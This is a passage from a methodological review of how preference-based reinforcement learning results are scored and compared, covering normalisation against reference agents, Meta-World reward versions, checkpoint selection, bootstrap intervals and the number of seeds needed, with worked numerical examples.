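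| flow-merge-random | 117.0 | 160.3 | 334.0 | 75.9 | 156.1 |
| flow-ring-random | −166.2 | −42.5 | 14.3 | 13.4 | 13.4 |

With BEAR as the reference agent, the return of 1,044 on halfcheetah-expert would score 11 instead of 176. The score of 176 therefore reflects how badly AWR learned from that dataset. CQL did even worse there with the true reward, returning 258.2, while a CQL agent trained with all rewards set to zero returned 3,546.6. With the true-reward CQL agent as the reference, the zero-reward agent would score 704.

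No algorithm is best in every environment, so switching every study to BEAR would not solve the problem. In the medium maze, BEAR did worse than a random policy and AWR did best. Shin and colleagues also ran their preference-learning method with CQL in that maze, and one version scored 115.4. If that score uses CQL's own reference return of 107.9, the agent's return was about 118. Their best AWR agent had a higher return, about 122, but scored only 86.4 because its score was measured against a stronger reference agent.

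### Small denominators

On kitchen-complete the reference agent scored only 0.3, so a gain of 0.03 adds ten points to the normalised score. The top normalised score of 158.8 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.48. That result would be about 60 if it were normalised against the 0.8 that BEAR and CQL reached with the true reward.

Shin and colleagues attribute this result to shaping and report that the preference-trained agents also learned faster. The kitchen's reward is sparse, as in the microwave example, so the explanation is plausible. But each score averages three seeds, and the results change greatly when the researchers summarise them by the interquartile mean (IQM):

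| Way of choosing pairs to label | Mean | IQM |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.6 | 75.2 |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 105.0 | 138.5 |
| Ensemble, information gain | 158.8 | 102.8 |
| Dropout, disagreement | 48.5 | 82.6 |
| Dropout, information gain | 65.4 | 125.7 |

The dropout methods switch off random parts of a single reward model instead of training several. For three scores $R_1 < R_2 < R_3$, the IQM is $(0.25R_1 + R_2 + 0.25R_3)/1.5$. If none of the scores is negative, this is at most 1.25 times the mean. The last row has an IQM almost twice its mean, so the two columns must come from different runs or use different scales. Shaping may well have helped in the kitchen environment, but we can't tell from these numbers by how much. On halfcheetah-expert, four of the five methods have a mean above 100, but only one has an IQM above 100 (127.3).

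In the appendix, Shin and colleagues compute the degradation percentage by dividing by the reference agent's return alone, which can make even a small difference look large when that return is close to zero. On halfcheetah-random, BEAR returned 0.8 with the true reward and −0.5 with all rewards set to zero, and the reported degradation is 160.5%. The formula from their main text would give 0.5%.

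The same problem affects a ratio averaged over training, as in Metcalf and colleagues' study of REED. Suppose the reference agent returns 20, 400, 700 and 800 at four points, and the preference-trained agent returns 60, 360, 630 and 720. The ratios are 3.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 1.43. The preference-trained agent was behind at every point except the first, when neither agent had learned much. REED's scores of 1.1 on Quadruped-walk could reflect an early lead like this, a better final policy, or both.

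### Returns below zero

B-Pref's plain ratio works on its walking tasks because their rewards are never negative. On flow-ring-random, the traffic task in the last row of the algorithm table, it gives worse agents higher scores. The random policy scores −166.2/−42.5, or 391%, while an agent with a return of −21.25, half as far from zero as the reference agent's, scores 50%.

Even when returns are positive, the plain ratio depends on an arbitrary constant in the reward. If two agents return 600 and 800 over 1,000 steps, the ratio is 0.75. Adding 1 to the reward at every step does not change which behaviour is better, but it raises the returns to 1,600 and 1,800 and the ratio to 0.89.

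Subtracting the random policy's return $J_{\text{rand}}$ solves both problems:

$$S = \frac{J_{\text{pref}} - J_{\text{rand}}}{J_{\text{ref}} - J_{\text{rand}}}$$

On flow-ring-random, the random policy now scores 0%, the reference agent scores 100%, and the agent that returned −21.25 scores (−21.25 + 166.2)/(−42.5 + 166.2), or 117%. In the example with the added constant, if the random policy returned 100 before the change and 1,100 after, the score is 71% both times.

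This version still works only if the reference agent does better than the random policy. On flow-merge-random, BEAR trained on the true reward returned 75.9 and the random policy returned 117.0, so the denominator is −41.1. If BEAR were the reference agent, AWR's return of 160.3 would score −105%, while a BEAR agent trained on a constant reward, which returned 62.1, would score 134%.

Subtracting the random policy's return also doesn't show whether the labels mattered. On flow-ring-random, the AWR agent scores 98.5% even when it is trained with every reward set to zero. Subtracting the return of a zero-reward agent instead does show whether the labels mattered, but it often leaves a much smaller denominator. On this dataset, the denominator would fall from 123.7 to 1.8.

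### Errors in the denominator

The reference agent's average return comes from a handful of runs and is as uncertain as any other average. Dividing every preference-trained run by one fixed reference value hides that uncertainty. For independent sets of runs with averages $P$ and $R$ and standard errors $s_P$ and $s_R$, the standard error of the ratio is approximately

$$\text{SE}\left(\frac{P}{R}\right) \approx \frac{P}{R}\sqrt{\left(\frac{s_P}{P}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{s_R}{R}\right)^2}$$

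Suppose the preference-trained agent averages 600 with a standard error of 60, and the reference agent averages 800 with a standard error of 80. Each average has a relative error of 10%. The ratio is 0.75 and its standard error is $0.75 \times \sqrt{0.01 + 0.01}$, or about 0.11, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.96. Treating the 800 as exact would reduce the standard error to 0.075 and narrow the interval to 0.60 to 0.90.

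Subtracting a random policy's return makes the relative errors larger. If that policy returns exactly 200, the score falls to 400/600, or 0.67, and its standard error rises to about 0.13.

Chance alone can easily push scores above 100%. By the same arithmetic, if both agents have a true average of 800 and a standard error of 80, the preference-trained agent will score above 100% half the time and above 110% about a quarter of the time. In a table with dozens of scores, some will be well above 100% even if no method has any advantage.

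The formula is unreliable when the denominator's standard error is a large fraction of the denominator, as it may be in the kitchen. Researchers can instead resample the preference-trained runs and the reference runs separately, recompute the ratio of their averages, and repeat this several thousand times. If some resampled denominators fall near or below zero, the ratio is not useful, and the difference between the two returns is a better summary. Lee and colleagues resample runs to get B-Pref's intervals but do not state whether they resample the reference agent's runs too.

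How a study averages its scores also matters once some of them exceed 100%. The supplement to B-Pref includes the optimality gap, which averages how far scores fall short of a target and ignores any excess. Scores of 1.3 and 0.7 on two tasks average 1.0, which suggests that the method matches the reference agent. With a target of 1, the optimality gap is 0.15, because the surplus on one task cannot offset the shortfall on the other. The size of a possible surplus also varies by task, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. LiRE could have scored up to 178% on the wall task, where the reference agent succeeded 56.3% of the time, but no more than 100% on Drawer Open, where the reference agent never failed. Tasks with the weakest reference agents can therefore raise an average of these ratios the most, so readers also need both agents' success rates or returns for each task.

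## Whether the reference agent had equal strength, tuning and information

A weak reference agent can push a preference-trained agent's normalised score above 100%, but the strongest available algorithm isn't always the right replacement. If the two agents use different learning algorithms, the gap between their scores no longer measures how much performance the preference-trained agent lost by having to learn its reward.

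Papers often merge two comparisons here. Training the same algorithm on the true reward isolates the cost of learning the reward. Training the best available algorithm on the true reward shows how far the whole system is from the state of the art. Write $J_{\text{same}}$ and $J_{\text{best}}$ for the true returns of those two reference agents. Then

$$\frac{J_{\text{pref}}}{J_{\text{best}}} = \frac{J_{\text{pref}}}{J_{\text{same}}} \times \frac{J_{\text{same}}}{J_{\text{best}}}$$

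Suppose the preference-trained agent gets a return of 720, the same algorithm trained on the true reward gets 800, and the best algorithm gets 960. The preference-trained agent then has 75% of the best return. That 75% is the product of 720/800 (90%), which better reward learning can improve, and 800/960 (83%), which depends on the choice of algorithm.

### How far the usual reference agents trail the leaders

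Most PbRL studies train their reference agent with SAC (2018), PPO (2017) or IQL (2022). On the hardest tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, newer algorithms score far higher than SAC. *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) compared several algorithms on the tasks with a simulated dog or humanoid. The table gives interquartile means after a million steps, as a fraction of the maximum return of 1,000.

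| Algorithm | Uses a learned model of the environment? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | no | 0.069 |
| TD-MPC2 | yes, to plan ahead | 0.527 |
| SimbaV2 | no | 0.808 |
| BRO | no | 0.864 |
| WIMLE | yes, to generate extra training data | 0.897 |

WIMLE's score is 13 times SAC's. A preference-trained SAC agent that scored 0.062 on these tasks would have a normalised return of 90%, but its score would be only 7% of WIMLE's.

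The gap must be much smaller on B-Pref's Walker-walk, where the maximum return is 1000. RIME, which trains its policy with SAC, reached 741 there with 30% of its labels wrong, so no algorithm could beat it by more than 35%.

Newer algorithms also learn faster. In *EfficientTDMPC*, Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) claim the fastest learning on 28 DeepMind Control tasks and on HumanoidBench, a suite of humanoid robot tasks. Across the two suites, their agent matched the final performance of BMPC, an earlier planning method, with 57% fewer environment steps. They divide every score by BMPC's, so their results cannot be added to the table above. They train for only 200,000 steps on the 21 easier DeepMind Control tasks, whereas Metcalf and colleagues trained for 500,000 in their crowd-label study. In both papers, the winning method's designers ran the comparison.

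Recent Meta-World scores are harder to apply to PbRL. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) trained single agents on many tasks at once. Soft Modularization, one of their two best methods, succeeded in 84.9% of attempts on a set of ten tasks and 65.8% on all fifty. PbRL studies usually train a separate agent for each task, so these figures do not show how far the SAC agents in those studies are from the best. For agents that learn from camera images, *V-Simba* (2026) uses DrQ-v2, A-LIX, DrM, TACO, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q as baselines on DeepMind Control, Meta-World and Adroit. These baselines include none of the three usual PbRL reference algorithms.

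Reference agents trained with the same algorithm can differ in strength. On D4RL's hopper-medium-replay data, IQL trained on the true reward scored 61.0 in Li and colleagues' experiments and 92.3 in Rajaram and colleagues' experiments. The two teams used different settings and scoring procedures. A preference-trained agent that scored 75 would have a normalised return of 123% against the first IQL agent and 81% against the second.

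Rajaram and colleagues' results also include a comparison between different algorithms. On hopper-medium-expert, their IQL reference agent scored 80.8. Preference Transformer, which also trains its policy with IQL, scored 89.6. DPPO, which learns a policy from preferences without a reward model or IQL, scored 108.1. Preference Transformer's lead of about 9 points over the reference agent comes from the reward or from chance, since scores varied widely between runs and episodes. DPPO's lead of 27 points could also come from how it trains the policy. Isolating the cause would require a version of DPPO that learns from the true reward.

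### What the two agents should share

In the same-algorithm comparison, everything except the reward should match.

| Resource | Why it should be equal |
|---|---|
| Environment steps, including label-free practice | More experience usually raises the return, whatever the reward |
| Action repeat | An agent that holds each action for two steps makes half as many decisions in the same simulated time |
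| Network size | A larger network can represent a better policy |
| Updates per step | More updates extract more learning from the same experience |
| Exploration bonuses | A bonus can lead an agent to successes that the other agent never finds |
| Observations and episode endings | Either can reveal information about the task |
| Tuning effort | More attempts find better settings, and also luckier ones |

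Label-free practice is easy to leave out of the step count. Suppose a preference-trained agent practises for 50,000 steps, trains for another 500,000 and reaches a return of 675. If the reference agent reaches 700 after 500,000 steps and 750 after 550,000, the preference-trained agent's normalised return is 96% when the practice steps are left out and 90% when they are counted.

Action repeat causes a similar error. *Dream-MPC* (2026) uses an action repeat of 2 on DeepMind Control and Meta-World, so 500,000 decisions correspond to a million simulator steps. Anyone who copies a score at "500,000 steps" from another paper has to check whether that paper counted decisions or simulator steps.

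Changes to the learning algorithm can also matter more than changes to the reward. Evers and colleagues' improvements to BMPC together raised the area under the learning curve by 56% on five tasks. In a separate test, replacing BMPC's single dynamics model with four raised it by 22%. If a PbRL method adopted these improvements and its reference agent did not, readers could mistake the gain for better use of labels.

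The two agents should have equal resources, except for the computation used to train the reward model. B-Pref's preference-trained agents fit three extra networks to the labels, and the reference agent does not need these networks. That computation is part of learning from preferences, so researchers should report it but need not give the reference agent the same amount.

Lee and colleagues gave SAC and PPO the same kind of label-free pre-training as PEBBLE and PrefPPO. This makes the gap between PEBBLE and SAC better evidence about the learned reward, because otherwise PEBBLE might have beaten SAC just by having seen more varied states, even if its labels had taught it little. But SAC might be stronger if it trained on a dense true reward from the first step, so a study of the distance to the state of the art should try SAC both ways. Lee and colleagues also write that they applied disagreement-based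 query selection to all methods, including SAC and PPO, but this can't affect agents trained on the true reward, because they make no queries.

PEBBLE and PrefPPO are less closely matched. PrefPPO trained for more than three times as many steps. On the DeepMind Control tasks, PEBBLE's networks had two layers of 1,024 units, while PrefPPO's had three layers of 256. If both counts refer to hidden layers, PEBBLE had about eight times as many connections between hidden layers. The comparison therefore ranks two complete systems and does not show the effect of any single difference between them.

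Lee and colleagues also optimised all settings of every method separately for each environment. This prevents a method from losing only because its default settings suit a task badly. It also means that each score estimates what the method can do after a search on that same task. The search cannot be identical for both agents, because some settings exist only in PbRL. For PrefPPO on Meta-World, the researchers chose among four intervals between feedback sessions and five numbers of queries per session, which gives 20 combinations that do not apply to the PPO reference agent.

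### Two reward functions under the name Meta-World

Equal treatment also requires the same true reward, which can differ even between experiments that name the same benchmark. McLean and colleagues found that Meta-World's developers replaced its original reward functions (V1) with new ones (V2) without clearly documenting the change, and that papers then compared results across the two.

The versions differ greatly in scale. In the pick-and-place task, the V1 reward starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per step on success, while the V2 reward runs from 0 to 10.

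McLean and colleagues re-ran three methods for learning many tasks at once, with ten seeds each. The table compares the success rates they measured, in percent, with those Hendawy and colleagues published in 2024 when they introduced MOORE.

| Tasks | Result | SM | MOORE | PaCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | published | 71.8 | 88.7 | 85.4 |
| Ten | re-run with V1 | 71.4 | 61.4 | 26.2 |
| Ten | re-run with V2 | 84.9 | 83.2 | 73.6 |
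| Fifty | published | 61.0 | 72.9 | 57.3 |
| Fifty | re-run with V1 | 60.6 | 61.2 | 18.6 |
| Fifty | re-run with V2 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 58.4 |

In the published results on ten tasks, MOORE leads SM by 16.9 points. When both are re-run with V2 rewards, SM leads by 1.7 points, and with V1 rewards it leads by 10. SM's published score almost exactly matches its V1 re-run, but MOORE's is much closer to its V2 re-run. The reward version explains only part of the reversal. Between the published results and the V2 re-run, the gap shifts by 18.6 points in SM's favor. SM's score rises by 13.1 points and MOORE's falls by 5.5, and MOORE's drop may reflect differences between the two implementations.

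The choice of version affected some algorithms more than others. Among methods that learn to adapt quickly to new tasks, MAML did about as well with either version, but RL² did much worse with V1. McLean and colleagues suggest that this is because RL² receives the raw reward as an input.

*Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) had already attributed the difference between its baseline results and those in the original Meta-World paper to the rewritten rewards.

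In PbRL, the reward version affects the labels as well as the reference agent. Suppose one 25-step segment outscores another by 1% of the maximum reward per step. Their totals differ by 2.5 under V2 and by 300 under V1, so B-Pref's Stoc teacher would prefer the better segment 92% of the time under V2 and practically always under V1. Scale doesn't affect an oracle's labels, but they could still change if the two versions rank some segments differently.

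Reward scale could also handicap the reference agent. B-Pref keeps the learned reward between −1 and 1, whereas the V1 reward reaches about 1,200. In McLean and colleagues' experiments, the network that predicts future returns made much larger errors with V1 than with V2, and agents trained on V1 succeeded less often. Those agents learned many tasks at once, which is harder when reward scales differ between tasks, so an agent that learns one task may suffer less. Training a reference agent on a rescaled true reward would show whether scale explains a preference-trained agent's lead.

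McLean and colleagues' new release lets researchers select either version by name. They advise reporting the version and running one's own baselines instead of copying published scores. Copying remains common because it saves computation. Evers and colleagues, for example, took their SAC, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 results from files released with BMPC. They list these sources and mark a baseline that ran on a different version of the humanoid robot, so readers can at least see where the conditions differ.

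### Choosing settings and checkpoints by true return

PbRL researchers hide the true reward during training, but it can still affect which results they report. During training they save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and evaluate them by true return. If they report the best checkpoint, or the settings that gave the highest true return, they have used information that nobody would have on a task without a reward.

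Some of the gain from such a choice is luck. A policy's measured return depends on the episodes that happen to make up the evaluation, and picking the highest of several measurements favours lucky ones. If $n$ independent evaluations have the same true average $\mu$ and normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected value of the highest is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest}] = \mu + c_n\,\sigma$$

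| Evaluations, $n$ | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_n$ | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

Even if all 20 checkpoints are equally good, the best of their 20 evaluations lies about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. Suppose each checkpoint has a true average return of 700 and an evaluation has a standard deviation of 50. The best evaluation will be about 793, which raises the normalised return from 88% to 99% against a reference agent that returns 800. Evaluating the selected checkpoint again on new episodes would bring the score back to about 700.

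Taking the best reading for both agents does not always cancel the error, because it inflates the noisier agent's score more. If both have a true average of 700, but the standard deviation is 100 for the preference-trained agent and 30 for the reference agent, their best readings out of 20 are about 887 and 756. The normalised return is then 117%, although the agents are equally good.

New episodes do not remove the rest of the gain. Suppose the true averages of three successive checkpoints are 500, 800 and 300, because the agent first learned the task and then began to exploit errors in its learned reward. The middle checkpoint is the best, but a user without the true reward would not know to stop there, and the last checkpoint would probably score highest on the learned reward. Reporting 800 hides this failure, which a test of the learned reward ought to detect.

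The setting with the highest true return in a search over 20 is partly better and partly luckier than the others. If the competing method ran with only one setting, it had no such chance to benefit from luck. Training the chosen setting again with new seeds removes this luck, but the choice still relied on the true return.

Simulated labels also hide how much human labelling a search over settings would require. In online training, each setting produces its own behaviour and needs its own labels. Trying 20 settings with 10,000 labels each, one of PEBBLE's budgets on Meta-World, would use 200,000 labels. At three to five seconds per label, that is 167 to 278 hours of work. A reported budget of 10,000 labels covers only the final configuration.

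### The averaging procedure in SARA

Rajaram and colleagues use a scoring procedure for their method, SARA, that reduces the element of luck. They credit it to Hejna and colleagues (2024). It has four steps:

1. Every five epochs (an epoch is a fixed amount of training), run the policy for ten episodes.
2. Average the last eight evaluations, which gives a running mean over 80 episodes.
3. Average the running means of the eight seeds at each point in training.
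4. Report the highest value that this combined average reaches.

They criticise earlier PbRL studies for either not explaining how scores were computed or averaging each seed's maximum score, which can inflate the result. An example with two seeds and three checkpoints shows why it matters whether the maximum is taken before or after averaging.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
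| Seed A | 60 | 90 | 65 |
| Seed B | 80 | 60 | 65 |
| Average | 70 | 75 | 65 |

The two seeds' best results are 90 and 80, which average 85. Averaging the seeds at each checkpoint and then taking the maximum gives 75, and the final checkpoints average 65. Averaging first requires all seeds to share one stopping point, so a lucky result in one seed has less influence.

The running mean also reduces the overestimate from picking the best score. If a ten-episode evaluation has a standard deviation of 50, averaging eight evaluations from each of eight seeds reduces it to 50/√64, or about 6. The best of 20 such averages would exceed the true average by about 12 points instead of 93, counting only noise from the evaluation episodes. That noise can be large, as on the simulated hand tasks, where Rajaram and colleagues saw normalised scores from below zero to 179 within one set of ten episodes.

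SARA's procedure still uses true return to choose the stopping point, separately for every dataset, method and rate of label error. A method that peaks early and then deteriorates is therefore judged by its peak. B-Pref avoids this by reporting performance after training has levelled off. But Rajaram and colleagues did score their IQL reference agent in the same way as the preference-trained agents, which is not true of many comparisons that use copied scores.

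The reference agent and all the methods that use IQL share IQL settings taken from earlier papers. Those settings match the ones that IQL's designers recommend for training on the true reward, so if they favour any method, it is probably the reference agent. SARA's reward model trained for 2,000, 4,000 or 10,000 epochs depending on the dataset, and any use of true return to choose those lengths would have favoured SARA.

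Sensitivity tests can show how much such choices matter. Rajaram and colleagues tuned how strongly SARA rewards similarity to preferred behaviour and penalises similarity to rejected behaviour. On hopper-medium-replay, four combinations of these settings scored between 83.9 and 84.7, a difference of less than a point. The number of groups SARA divides the labelled segments into mattered more. SARA scored between 84.5 and 85.0 with two, three or four groups, but 76.8 with sixteen.

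### When tuning by true return is fair

One defense of tuning by true return is that it compares methods at their best. A new method may fail with its first settings for reasons unrelated to its central idea, and rejecting it for that would be a mistake. Tuning by true return is therefore reasonable if the aim is to find out whether an idea can work.

The defence holds if each method gets the same number of attempts and the final scores come from new seeds. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* treats its methods equally in another way, by tuning neither the new method nor the baselines. This takes less compute, but it favours whichever method the existing settings suit.

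The defence is much weaker for claims about how well a method would work on a task without a reward. There a user needs a method that works with settings chosen in advance, and the best-case ranking may be wrong:

| Method | Return with the best of 20 settings | Average return over all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 500 |
| B | 850 | 800 |

A ranks higher when both methods are compared at their best settings, but B is the better choice for a user who can't tell good settings from bad ones. The two rankings agree only when the methods are about equally sensitive to their settings, or when good settings carry over from tasks that have a reward.

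Tuning both agents equally does not always reflect practice. An engineer who has written a reward can use it to choose settings and checkpoints, but someone who has only preferences cannot. Researchers who want to measure what is lost by not having a reward should therefore tune the reference agent by true return and the preference-trained agent without it. If they want to measure only how well the learned reward trains a policy, they should give both agents the same settings or the same search over settings.

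Researchers can tune preference-trained agents without the true return by fixing the stopping point in advance, or by choosing settings on one group of tasks and testing on another. They can also base settings on features of the task that anyone can observe. Evers and colleagues, for instance, make their agent avoid uncertain plans only on tasks where an episode can end early. They derived this rule partly from their own test tasks and acknowledge they have not shown that it works on other benchmarks. Researchers could also choose settings by the learned reward's accuracy on unseen labels, but Tien and colleagues' agents failed with learned rewards that were more than 90% accurate.

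The teacher could also choose between finished agents. A knockout between 20 checkpoints takes 19 matches, so showing the teacher ten pairs of clips per match would take 190 labels. Those labels should count towards the feedback budget, but they would add little to a budget of thousands.

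## How many seeds a comparison needs

Even when two methods have equal tuning and information, the worse one can score higher by chance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained the TRPO algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings but different seeds, then plotted the average of five runs against the average of the other five. The two curves looked like they came from different algorithms.

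This shows that five runs can mislead, but not how often. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and a test with a 5% error rate would give a significant difference for about six of them on average.

Researchers disagree about the remedy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) accept that many laboratories can do only a handful of runs per task, so they pool runs across many tasks and summarise them with statistics that a few extreme scores cannot distort. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend calculating beforehand how many runs a comparison needs. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that the size of typical experiments often conflicts with the need for statistical evidence, and they too put the evidence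 first. In *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue that rigorous benchmarking often takes more computation than researchers have, and that researchers also need another kind of experiment.

### Planning the runs on one task

A comparison can find a difference that does not exist or miss one that does. Its power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. For two methods with the same spread between runs, the number of runs each needs is approximately

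$$n = \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_{\text{power}})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for a 5% false positive rate, and $z_{\text{power}}$ is 0.84 for 80% power. If success rates have a standard deviation of 15 points between runs and the smallest difference worth detecting is 10 points, then $n = 2 \times 2.8^2 \times 225/100$, or about 36 runs per method. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take four times as many.

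The next table gives the power of smaller experiments in the same example.

| Runs per method | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting a 10-point difference | 10% | 15% | 29% | 54% | 80% |

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With five runs per method and a measured spread of 15, a difference must be about 22 points or more to be significant. If the true difference is 10, every significant result in the right direction is therefore at least twice the true difference.

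The main weakness of such planning is that researchers have to estimate $\sigma$ from a pilot study. If five pilot runs have a standard deviation of 15, the true value could plausibly lie between 9 and 43, and the formula then gives a required number of runs between 13 and 290. A pilot can show that three runs are far too few, but it cannot determine the right number precisely.

Someone who trains a single agent also wants to know how badly one run might turn out, which the average doesn't show. For this purpose, Patterson and colleagues discuss tolerance intervals, which describe where most individual runs fall. With ten runs, we can be 95% confident only that the range from the lowest to the highest will contain at least about 61% of future runs. Raising that share to 90% takes 46 runs.

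### Pooling runs over several tasks

Agarwal and colleagues' approach begins with scores on a common scale, such as normalised returns. Suppose a method has these twelve scores, from three runs on each of four tasks:

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 55 | 90 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| D | 85 | 95 | 100 |

The interquartile mean (IQM) leaves out the three lowest and three highest of these scores. The remaining scores are 50, 55, 60, 70, 80 and 85, so the IQM is 66.7. The ordinary mean is 64.6.

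A stratified bootstrap then estimates the uncertainty of that number:

1. For each task separately, draw three scores at random from its three runs, allowing repeats. Task A might give 20, 20 and 40.
2. Pool the twelve drawn scores and compute their IQM.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the resulting IQMs. The range of the others is the 95% interval.

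"Stratified" means every task keeps its three runs in every repetition. The interval therefore reflects chance differences between runs but not the choice of tasks. A different set of four tasks might give a very different result.

A performance profile keeps the information that an average discards. For each threshold $\tau$, it gives the share of runs that score above it, with every task counting equally:

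$$F(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\text{number of runs on task } i \text{ with a score above } \tau}{N}$$

$M$ is the number of tasks and $N$ the number of runs on each. Compare the method in the example with a steadier one that scores 65 in every run:

| Method | IQM | Runs above 25 | Runs above 50 | Runs above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | 66.7 | 92% | 67% | 42% |
| Steady | 65.0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

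The IQMs are nearly equal, but the profiles cross. The steady method is safer if a score of 50 is enough, but the variable method is the only choice if the user needs 75.

The example also shows that the IQM can hide poor results. All three scores from Task A fall in the lowest quarter, so the method could have scored zero on that task without changing its IQM. This matters in preference-based RL because agents sometimes fail completely after learning a bad reward. If seven of nine runs score 0.9 and two score −1, the IQM is 0.9 and the mean is 0.48.

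The 36 runs in the earlier example could all be on one task, or split into nine runs on each of four tasks. If the spread and the average lead stay the same, both designs detect a 10-point lead about equally often. The single-task design tests whether a method is better on that task, while the four-task design tests whether it is better on average across the four. Nine runs per task give good evidence about the average but weak evidence about each task, yet papers usually make both kinds of claim.

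Bootstrap intervals are too narrow with few runs because resampling can only reuse existing scores. With three runs, a bootstrap interval for the average of roughly normal scores on one task is about 37% as wide as it should be. This rises to 63% with five runs and 82% with ten. Pooling over many tasks corrects most of the problem, but with three runs per task the interval is still about 18% too narrow. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test over the bootstrap for small samples, while Agarwal and colleagues prefer intervals to yes-or-no tests. PbRL studies rarely have the dozens of tasks that make pooling most effective, so Colas and colleagues' advice applies strongly to them.

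### Chance in the labels and the learned reward

The advice so far applies to any reinforcement learning experiment. PbRL adds sources of randomness that an agent trained on the true reward does not face.

One source of variation between seeds is the reward model's initialization. In *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, Verma and Kambhampati (2023) report that untrained reward models differ greatly from seed to seed. An untrained network arbitrarily gives some states higher rewards than others, and in online training those differences can influence what the agent does first and therefore what the teacher sees. Verma and Kambhampati reduced the variation between runs by starting with a model that predicts uniform rewards across states.

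The choice of queries is another source of variation between seeds. In Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use comparisons to learn a correction to a flawed hand-written reward. In each round on two of their four tasks, they sample 19 trajectories from each of two policies and label all 361 pairs between the two groups. Although there are many labels, they all depend on which 38 trajectories were sampled.

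Their simulated teacher also draws its labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula. If it is right 90% of the time on pairs of a certain difficulty, 361 such pairs will include about 36 wrong labels, and a new run will have a different set of errors. In their experiments, each new seed changes the trajectories and the labels together.

Choi and colleagues' results suggest how much this adds. On all eight of their main tasks, LiRE's reported spread was at least about twice the reference agents'. Part of this reflects those agents' high success rates, since scores close to 100% cannot vary much. But on the dial-turning task, the averages were similar (79.1% and 75.4%) and the spreads were still 11.0 and 5.5. If one agent's standard deviation is twice the other's, its variance is four times as large, and the most efficient split of a fixed number of runs gives it two-thirds of them.

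### Why ten policies on one reward model are not ten runs

In offline training, a researcher can fit one reward model and then train several policies on it. These policies share whatever errors the reward model happened to learn. Write $\sigma_r^2$ for the variance that comes from the reward model, including its labels, and $\sigma_p^2$ for the variance between policies trained on the same model. With $m$ reward models and $k$ policies on each, the variance of the overall average is

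$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{m\,k}$$

Training more policies per model shrinks only the second term. Suppose $\sigma_r = 12$ and $\sigma_p = 9$, which give the standard deviation from the earlier example, since $\sqrt{12^2 + 9^2} = 15$.

| Reward models | Policies on each | Policies in total | Standard error | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 12.3 | 1.5 |
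| 5 | 2 | 10 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 4.0 | 14 |

Ten policies trained on one reward model estimate the mean score only as precisely as one and a half independent runs. The ten scores would have a standard deviation of about 9, so a researcher who treated them as independent would report a standard error of $9/\sqrt{10}$, or 2.8, which is less than a quarter of the correct value. Even with a thousand policies on that reward model, the correct standard error would be 12.

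The last row has the design of the Fragility study. With the variances in this example, its fifty agents would be worth fourteen independent runs. That is still a sensible design when new labels are expensive. If a reward model with its labels costs $c_r$ and a policy costs $c_p$, the best number of policies per reward model is

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{c_r}{c_p}\cdot\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_r^2}}$$

If a reward model, including its labels, costs nine times as much as a policy, this gives $k = \sqrt{9 \times 81/144} = 2.25$, so two policies per reward model would be about right. With free simulated labels and a reward model that trains quickly, one policy per reward model is best.

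### Testing a published lead

Choi and colleagues' results on Sweep Into show how hard it can be to judge a lead from a printed table. With 500 labels and six seeds, LiRE succeeded in 49.1 ± 15.9% of attempts. The best rival was Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), which learns a policy without a separate reward model and succeeded in 32.2 ± 7.4%. Welch's t-test compares two averages without assuming equal spreads:

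$$t = \frac{\bar x_1 - \bar x_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

If the figures after the ± are standard deviations across the six seeds, the lead of 16.9 points has a standard error of 7.1, and $t$ is 2.37. The test's formula for unequal spreads gives 7 degrees of freedom, for which the 5% threshold is also about 2.37. The 95% interval for the lead runs from roughly 0 to 34 points.

The ± is probably not the standard deviation of the six seed averages, though. On Drawer Open with 1,000 labels, the same table gives LiRE's result as 99.73 ± 0.85. Because no success rate can exceed 100%, six seed averages with a mean of 99.73 are most spread out when five are 100 and one is 98.4, and even then their standard deviation is only 0.65. But Choi and colleagues averaged the last five policies from each run, which makes 30 scores, and the standard deviation of those could be 0.85. For example, 27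 scores of 100%, two of 98% and one of 96% have a mean of 99.73 and a standard deviation of 0.85.

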